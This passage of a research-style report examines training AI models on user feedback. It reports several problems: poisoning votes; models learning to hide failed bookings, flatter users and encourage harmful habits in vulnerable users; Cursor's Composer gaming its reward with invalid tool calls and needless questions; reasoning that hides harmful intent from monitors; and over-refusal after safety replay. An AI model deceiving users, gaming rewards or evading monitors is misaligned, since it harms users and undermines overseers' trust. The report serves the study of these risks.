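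A reputation score can give less weight to users who have cast false votes before. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tests a scheme of this kind for reports filed by AI agents. A reporter with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

An agent's reputation starts at 2/3. If the agent files two false reports for every valid one, its reputation falls to about 1/3 but never reaches zero, so it can continue indefinitely. The researchers respond by making a false report lower reputation more than a valid one raises it. This requires somebody to check which reports are false, but many votes express a taste that nobody can check. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that raters who know how a system combines their votes may gain by misreporting their preferences, so even a genuine user with a good record may vote dishonestly.

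Quarantining new data allows time for these checks. The agencies advise websites such as Wikipedia to freeze edits before releasing a copy of their data, so that reviewers can catch malicious changes. An operator could likewise hold new votes for two weeks and train only on those from accounts that still look legitimate. This delay would rule out updating the model every few hours on fresh votes. The agencies also say organisations should not store suspicious data, but an operator investigating a group of accounts needs to keep their votes, separate from the training data.

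Before accepting a batch of votes, an operator can train a trial model on it and compare that model with the current one. Bursztein recommends running both on the same traffic and requiring the trial model to pass a carefully chosen set of test cases. A test of general knowledge can miss a narrow attack, so the operator should take some test questions from the batch itself, especially on subjects where only a few accounts voted.

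### Telling drift from an attack

The agencies say that gradual change in a model's performance or data more likely indicates data drift, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely indicates an attack, because attackers often want large effects quickly. This reasoning makes sense for an intruder who might lose access at any moment, but someone with an ordinary user account has no such reason to hurry.

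The agencies' examples of drift also include sudden changes. If a supplier switches from miles to kilometres, every distance in its data changes overnight, even though there has been no attack.

In 2008, security researchers demonstrated an attack on a detector that learned what normal network traffic looked like. The attackers added slightly more traffic each week, so the detector learned to treat the higher level as normal. After three weeks of roughly 5 percent increases, they had a 50 percent chance of evading it. When trained on clean data, the detector missed only 4 percent of attacks.

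*The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) used a similar approach on a simulated social media feed. A language model read the feed and liked posts, and the feed favoured posts similar to its recent likes. The researchers wrote posts in five stages, starting close to the user's interests and moving gradually away, and inserted them all at once. The model's likes then drew in the later posts, which would otherwise have matched the user's interests too poorly to appear. The attack changed a ranking rather than a model's weights, but it shows that a feedback loop can turn one sudden intervention into a gradual change.

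Drift alarms are also poor at finding poisoned data. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tested attacks on models for networks of connected devices, found no clear overlap between the alarms and the samples whose labels the attacker had reversed. Drift detection can even help an attacker. In the malware-detection system that Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, the operator retrains on the samples that look least like the old data, so a poisoned sample is more likely to be selected if it looks new. However, some attacks that worked against the malware classifier worked less well against the drift detector, so running both makes attacks harder.

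An operator should also compare each candidate with an older, fixed version of the model. Suppose an alarm sounds when the rate of some answer changes by five percentage points between weekly updates. An attacker who moves the rate by two points a week never triggers the alarm, but after ten weeks it has moved by 20 points. The comparison with the older version reveals this change, but the operator needs the provenance records to see whether it came from thousands of unrelated users or from 40 accounts opened in the same week.

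### Keeping records and deleting personal data

Those records contain personal data. M3AAWG says that training data must avoid identifying information such as names and internet addresses, and warns that data can remain personal even after the obvious identifiers are removed. But internet addresses are among the best evidence of coordinated voting. An operator can keep identities out of the training data by using a random code there and storing the link between code and account in a separate table that only investigators can open.

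Deletion conflicts more directly with append-only storage. The NSA and its partners recommend such storage "where feasible" and accept that operators may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. They don't explain how operators can do this without compromising the record's integrity, or what to do when a user asks them to remove a recent conversation. In the rating system that Xiong and colleagues studied, reviewers can revoke a rating, but the ledger marks it as revoked and keeps it publicly visible.

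One compromise is to keep the votes and conversations in ordinary storage and put only their hashes in the append-only record. When a user asks for deletion, the operator erases the content and adds an entry recording the deletion. M3AAWG also recommends logging deletions. A vote contains so little information that someone could guess it by hashing every possibility, so the operator should mix a random secret into each hash and erase the secret along with the content. The record still shows that a vote existed and when it was deleted, but investigators can no longer examine the vote itself. An attacker could exploit this by requesting deletion soon after an update.

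To reliably remove a deleted vote's effect on the weights, the operator has to retrain from a version that was never trained on that vote. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much the results can reveal about any one person's data. Used during training, it would also limit how much an attacker could influence the model through one account, although the limit would be weaker for an attacker with many accounts. The noise can make the model less accurate.

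A chatbot trained on confidential conversations may also be too sensitive to offer to the public if its operator follows two pieces of guidance. M3AAWG recommends giving a model's weights the same classification as the most sensitive data used to train it, and the agencies say that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. To offer the chatbot publicly, the operator would have to remove the confidential material before training.

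### The same standards or stricter ones

Holding user votes to the same security standard as web-crawled data is already demanding. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't properly vet web-crawled data not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists. By the same standard, a company that can't vet its users' votes shouldn't train on them. Stricter rules for votes alone would leave web pages open to attack. They would also exclude some honest people, such as users without a phone number or with unusual questions, and this conflicts with the agencies' advice to use representative data.

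The argument for stricter standards is that feedback lets an attacker test and adjust an attack after every update. The operator also has less time to check each batch than it had to check the original data.

Stored votes need only the same security standards as other training data, since reversing a vote is no more dangerous than altering any other training example. Stricter standards make sense for deciding which votes to accept, and how strict they should be depends on how quickly votes reach the weights. A company that retrains every three months has time to investigate suspicious accounts before it uses their votes, but a company that updates every few hours should accept fewer votes from each account or train on older votes because it lacks that time.

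## When honest feedback rewards the wrong behaviour

Signatures, vote caps and account checks help an operator keep out dishonest votes, but honest votes can also make a model worse, and these measures don't prevent that. A thumbs-up records that a user approved of a reply when they voted, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like it. Those replies are usually helpful, but flattery, false reassurance and well-hidden mistakes can also earn a thumbs-up, and training reinforces them in the same way.

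### Approval and help

A simple reward from Cursor shows how approval becomes a training target. Its Tab model suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, its average reward is

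0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore pushes the model to show any suggestion with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The formula doesn't depend on whether the code works. A suggestion with a subtle bug that 60 percent of programmers accept earns 0.35 on average, while a correct but unfamiliar one that 30 percent accept earns only 0.05.

Users' ratings don't always reflect whether an answer helped them. People like to hear that they are right, so someone who shares a business plan may vote up praise and vote down an accurate list of its flaws. They also vote within minutes, but bad advice may not harm them until weeks later. And they can't object to errors they can't see. If an assistant wrongly reports that it has booked a flight, the traveller may thank it and discover only at the airport that there is no booking.

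Developers who pay people to rate replies face the same difficulties, but user votes add another. The model's input includes the user's own messages, and sometimes a stored profile, so it can learn which tricks work on which users. With paid raters, it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, because it usually has no information about the individual rater.

### Manipulation learned from simulated votes

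Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as those users would. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up votes and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down votes. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method Hillel and colleagues used in their attack, then repeated the process with the updated model. Once ratings stopped rising, they examined the version with the highest average rating, since a developer would probably choose that one.

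They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful habit, as if to a therapist | Support for the habit | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
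| A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that hints at their own view | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model gave some bad advice about risky actions and agreed with users' politics fairly often, but otherwise behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit asked about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, also became much more harmful after this training.

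In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is realistic for the failed bookings, because users can't see the error, but many people who seek help with an addiction would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice.

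Suppose, for example, that encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating from 4 to 9 and lowers everyone else's from 8 to 2. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a model that encourages nobody averages 7.92, one that encourages everybody averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. Training favours the last model, and a developer who watches the average rating sees a small improvement.

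At first, the user profiles gave the model an obvious cue, such as a note that the person was easily convinced. Williams and colleagues then replaced it with an arbitrary one, making susceptible users like red and the others like blue. The model learned even faster to target the susceptible users. When the researchers removed all differences from the opening messages, the model had to work out each user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent with others.

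Public tests mostly failed to detect the change. One sycophancy test checks whether a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution become kinder when the user claims to like it or to have written it. A third test measures toxic language. Scores often barely moved, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2 percent of the users in training were susceptible, the model's scores matched those of the starting model. None of these tests resembles a conversation with a vulnerable person about gambling, so a developer who relied on them would have passed a model that encouraged addiction.

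Asking the models to reason in writing before replying did not help much either. The researchers had not trained them on written reasoning. In that reasoning, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for openly bad intentions would have found few.

The team first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than before. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it had a side effect in the booking setting, where the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

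The filter missed this steering even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A language model used to judge finished models likewise recognised open encouragement of violence or drug use but often missed subtle steering. It also needed conversations like those used in training, which outside testers seldom have.

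These results don't show how often real users would train a model to behave this way. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting the risky choice always turned out well for the user. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points but argue that a small minority of susceptible users is enough for their conclusion. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

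### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case involving real users. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. OpenAI thought the votes had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

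The votes may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the faulty version's system prompt, which included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI's first fix also changed the system prompt, but it later wrote that system prompts affect a model's output less than training does.

Before the release, OpenAI had put the candidate through four kinds of checks:

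- **Offline tests.** These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- **Hands-on trials.** Experienced staff talked to the model. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. Even so, some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
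- **Safety tests.** These could stop a release, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A chatbot that praises a well-meaning user's bad idea falls largely outside both categories.
- **A small A/B test.** Live users appeared to like the new version. OpenAI judged this partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same signal it had just added to the training.

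OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the model despite the unease of some expert testers. It did so because the metrics were good, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The rollback began on Monday, April 28 and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

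OpenAI failed at verification as well as validation. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, as a critic told Fortune the day before the rollback. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. The A/B test came closest to validation because it involved real users in real conditions, but it measured whether they liked the model.

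Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on trials more weight. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was informal and the A/B test looked good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

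### Cursor's coding model

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, its engineers collect billions of fragments of text and code from people using the current version, turn their reactions into rewards, and adjust the weights. They then run the updated model through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and release it if they find no significant regressions.

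Jackson and colleagues explain that speed matters because training works best on data produced by the model being trained. With older data, they would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. A kept edit is better evidence that the model helped than a thumbs-up, because programmers have a reason to remove code that doesn't work. But they keep bugs they haven't noticed, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which leaves little time to find them.

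Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores, one of which involved the tools it calls to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid call, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

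The second case was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when instructions were unclear, as a good programmer would. But the reward never discouraged unnecessary questions, and without a correction the model would have made far fewer edits. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

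A model can raise its measured success rate by avoiding difficult work. Suppose programmers make 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard, and keep 90 percent of the edits for easy requests and 40 percent of the edits for hard ones. A model that attempts everything produces 70 lasting edits out of 100. If it asks questions instead of attempting the hard requests, it produces 54 lasting edits out of 60. The share that lasts rises from 70 to 90 percent, but programmers get 16 fewer lasting edits. An operator therefore has to track the number of edits as well as the share that lasts.

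The same check is useful for the Tab model, whose acceptance rate was both part of its training target and a measure of its success. Jackson and colleagues report that the new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer unwanted ones, as Cursor intended. The figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

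### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, since every step between a user's reaction and the final score may contain a flaw. But they argue that the cheating is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

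That last point is true by definition, but it assumes what is in doubt. In both of Cursor's examples, the reward failed to capture what users wanted. The engineers say monitoring revealed the excessive questions, and they don't mention complaints from users. A programmer who gets one unnecessary question has little reason to suspect a trend.

The GPT-4o update partly supports the argument. Once everyone had the model, its faults became clear within about two days, sooner than a test designed in advance might have found them. But the people in the A/B test were real users too, and their approval persuaded OpenAI to release the update. One likely reason the public found faults that the test missed is that hundreds of millions of people can complain publicly in their own words, while a small test reduces its users' reactions to averages. Cursor's fastest schedule allows nine more updates in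 two days, so training could reinforce a similar fault several times before anyone identified it.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show which kinds of cheating users would be slow to report. A traveller eventually discovers that a booking doesn't exist, but only long after rating the conversation. A gambler who enjoys the encouragement may never complain, and the other 98 percent of users see nothing wrong. However, the simulated users could only give ratings. Some real users would also have told friends, journalists or the company, and the experiments can't show how many.

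Cursor's argument is strongest when users notice a failure quickly and care about it. Much programming work meets both conditions, because broken code often stops a program from running. But code that skips a security check still runs, and Hillel and colleagues found that votes could make such code more common.

### Approval as both target and test

A developer who trains a model to win approval can't then rely on approval as the main test of the result. Suppose the approval a model gets, A, is the sum of how much it helps, H, and everything else about it that pleases users, E:

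A = H + E.

Among models that nobody has trained to win approval, differences in approval may mostly reflect differences in helpfulness, so votes are a reasonable guide. Training a model on approval then increases helpfulness or flattery, whichever is easier to increase. If a later A/B test shows that approval has risen by five points, the rise could come entirely from more help, entirely from more flattery, or from an increase in flattery that outweighs a drop in help.

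Votes are still useful in testing, because if a model trained to please users pleases them less, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI likewise observes that a thumbs-down usually indicates a real problem. A developer can therefore treat bad votes as a reason to stop a release without treating good votes as a reason to approve it.

The main test has to measure something that the reward doesn't. The operator of a booking assistant can check the airline's records, and the operator of a coding model can run the code and look for security faults. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, experts can judge a sample of replies without seeing the users' votes. These checks cost more than votes and cover fewer conversations. They also become less useful if the developer trains on their results.

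### What OpenAI has reported since

The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the reported sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. If the same scoring method produced both the reward and the test result, part of that improvement may come from replies that score better without being less sycophantic.

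OpenAI's early A/B tests are more persuasive evidence because they used real conversations and measured sycophancy itself instead of users' approval. In a random sample of replies, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common in replies to free users and 75 percent less common in replies to paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. With these tests, OpenAI fulfilled the promise to measure sycophancy, at least for that release.

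Later tests covered related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an October 3 update. It introduced a test set for emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The addendum also shows that OpenAI had begun to publish safety results for an update without a new model name.

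OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a broader method. Staff take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the candidate model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for known faults and looks for unfamiliar ones. This addresses a weakness of the public tests in the 2024 experiments, because the conversations resemble those users have with the model. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led those experiments, worked on the new method at OpenAI.

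*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives forecasts for 20 kinds of fault. When the frequency of a category of forbidden content changed substantially between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

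One of the 20 categories, asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing a task, closely resembles Composer's excessive questions. It occurred in 45 of every 100,000 replies from the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast a rate of 22.6 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 17.6. The simulation also forecast that emotional reliance would fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 32.1. The largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which happened 21 times as often as forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, which engineers may be able to fix.

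Sycophancy was not one of the 20 categories, although the list included replies that reinforce delusions. The method also can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A model that manipulated 2 percent of users would normally do so more often than that, so the greater danger is that the checking model would fail to detect it.

By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing detailed results for a routine ChatGPT update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the new models with earlier versions of ChatGPT, including separate updates from May and June. It includes tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long simulated conversations, but has no section on sycophancy. Sycophancy was still a problem, and in October 2026 *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was increasing its efforts to make ChatGPT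 disagree with users when it should. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI now gives more weight to long-term satisfaction, because tests of a finished model don't show how rewards were balanced during training.

OpenAI faced a similar choice with the August update to the one it faced in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7 percent for the June version to 90.1 percent for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, because experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and promised to investigate why the two results differed. This was better evidence than the 2025 votes, because it measured what the model wrote rather than how much users liked it. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so they overstate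 how often such replies occur in ordinary use. But live experiments can miss rare failures, and the decision fits poorly with OpenAI's promise to let signs of bad behaviour block a release even when an A/B test looks good.

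## What an update changes besides what it was meant to change

Even if a reward measures exactly what a developer wants, training on it can change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. Suppose a company retrains its customer-service model on conversations about refunds. The weights that produce the model's refund answers also help produce its answers about passwords and medicines. Training adjusts these weights to lower the error on the refund examples, regardless of how that affects the model's other answers.

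For a small training step, calculus gives an approximate rule. Let g(new) be the gradient of the error on the new examples, a list of numbers showing how fast that error grows as each weight increases. Let g(old) be the same list for an older skill, such as refusing dangerous requests. A training step of size η changes the error on the older skill by about

−η × (g(new) · g(old)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, practice on refunds also improves the older skill. If it is negative, the practice damages it. A model has thousands of skills and one set of weights, so some of these sums are likely to be negative.

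### Lost answers and spreading habits

A regression is a failure by the candidate model to do something that the current model does acceptably. For example, the candidate may score lower on a test, write slower code or take a ruder tone. A negative flip is a single test item that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of items the current model gets right that the candidate gets wrong. Suppose the current model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the candidate answers 840 correctly. If the candidate gained 100 correct answers and lost 60, its negative flip rate is 60/800, or 7.5 percent, even though its accuracy rose by four percentage points.

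Forgetting and transfer are two possible causes of the regressions and flips that a tester sees. Forgetting happens when later training overwrites something the model learned earlier. Transfer happens when a habit the model learned in one context appears in others. Tests of old abilities can detect forgetting, but the tester may have no test that covers a transferred habit.

### The goblin habit

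OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of transfer. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175 percent since the release and its use of "gremlin" 52 percent, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

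Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other replies.

The system prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one release to the next. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies from reinforcement learning that mentioned the creatures with replies to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the replies with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets staff checked.

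That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies with and without the prompt, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Developers reuse a model's replies as worked examples in later training, which could then strengthen the habit. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the worked examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

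The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, the company resorted to instructing the model not to mention them.

The case for transfer is good but incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward. That comparison would have shown how much of the rise in other replies came from the reward.

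A harmless habit is useful evidence about harmful ones because it is easy to measure. A program can count mentions of goblins exactly, whereas counting flattery or bad medical advice takes a judge who sometimes errs. Developers also have no safety reason to train a model out of mentioning goblins, so the counts show how a rewarded habit spreads when little discourages it. A harmful habit might spread less because other rewards discourage it, but it could also be harder to notice. Even with goblins, it took several months and several releases after the first count to find the cause.

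### Safety lost through ordinary training

Researchers have studied forgetting for longer, especially the loss of safe behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chatbots on one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness. The share of replies with the worst possible score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for a version of Meta's Llama 2. Replies about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning deteriorated more consistently than others, so a safety test without those subjects would have understated the damage.

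Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated this loss as forgetting and tried to prevent it. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 safety examples, then on one of three harmless tasks. Harmful requests succeeded 66.0 percent of the time after training on mathematics problems, 46.4 percent after programming, and 6.2 percent after judging whether film reviews were positive. The mathematics and film-review sets each had 5,000 examples, so the number of examples can't explain the tenfold difference.

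The most reliable remedy, Dark Experience Replay, stores some safety prompts along with the safe model's raw output scores for them. Training then minimises

error on the new task + λ × (candidate's scores − stored scores)²,

where λ sets how heavily drift from the earlier answers counts. With 250 stored examples, the success rate of harmful requests after mathematics training fell from 66.0 to 0.5 percent. The share of mathematics problems that the model solved fell from 24.8 to 22 percent. Airbnb's practice of mixing old examples with new ones relies on the same principle.

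The remedy can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In a version of the experiment where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the model trained with replay refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary training. A developer who adds safety examples to an update therefore also has to test for needless refusals.

These models were small and are now old, and their safety training was light compared with that of a current commercial chatbot. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model would lose in a 2026 update, but they do show that training on harmless data can be enough to make a model less safe.

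### Narrow training with broad effects

Some narrow training seems to introduce bad behaviour as well as erase good behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions on other matters. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers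 showed no such change, so the wrong answers caused it rather than the extra training. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the reward favoured inaccurate answers. This is closer to an update from user feedback, although real users wouldn't reward errors so consistently. When the team mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once wrong answers made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code data.

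Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the damaged copies. Training on bad car advice may therefore amplify a general bad character that the model had already learned from its training text. The pattern became more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, even though the 44 questions still detected no misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening individual patterns produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and the team traced the patterns to web documents about villains and domination.

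A few hundred bad examples can be enough to misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5 percent of that advice, roughly 300 examples, did as much harm. This is consistent with the higher thresholds for mixed data, because here there were no good examples to offset the bad ones.

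Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The most influential examples varied between models, so a data filter tuned on one version may work less well on the next.

Most of this research uses deliberately wrong answers written by a model, and Wang and colleagues saw weaker effects with human-written text. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used human answers from an online chemistry forum. They trained on the most upvoted answer to each question in one experiment and the most downvoted in another. Even the upvoted answers made the model misaligned on other subjects, though the downvoted answers caused more misalignment.

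A model that behaves well before an update can still become misaligned after it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that differed in how well they behaved beforehand. All four became misaligned after training on each of three narrow datasets, and their worst answers were about equally extreme.

Some researchers question how much of this is a distinct effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a Llama model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge model still marked 5.9 percent of its coherent answers as misaligned. Scoring the same sets of answers with different judges and cut-offs gave rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also argue that many studies haven't ruled out ordinary forgetting.

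A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence, and a developer comparing two versions should keep the judge and the cut-off the same. Rates near 45 percent are harder to dismiss. Forgetting also can't easily explain why Wang and colleagues found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Under either explanation, a tester has to look for the damage outside the subject of the update.

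### Regressions in code models

An update can also lower the ordinary quality of a model's output. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that gives a current model and a possible replacement the same Python programming tasks, ten times each, and compares the correctness, style and speed of their code. The table shows results on 164 algorithm problems.

| Change of model | What improved | What got worse |
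|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama to a version trained further on Kotlin, another programming language | 2 fewer incorrect solutions per 100 tasks | 13 more syntax errors per 100 tasks |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 4 fewer incorrect solutions per 100 tasks | 11 more missing imports or declarations per 100 tasks |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | 3 fewer incorrect solutions per 100 tasks | Slower code on 80 percent of tasks |

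Abbassi and colleagues suggest that the Kotlin exercises improved CodeLlama's logic but disrupted what it had learned about Python's grammar. All three changes would have passed a review that considered only the share of correct solutions.

The choice of tasks mattered as much as the choice of measure. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o looked like an improvement on the first set of tasks but a regression on a second set of 1,140 tasks, which were closer to everyday software work. On the second set, GPT-4o left out imports or declarations on 52 more tasks per 100 than GPT-3.5 Turbo and produced 12 more incorrect solutions per 100.

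### Small updates and small tests

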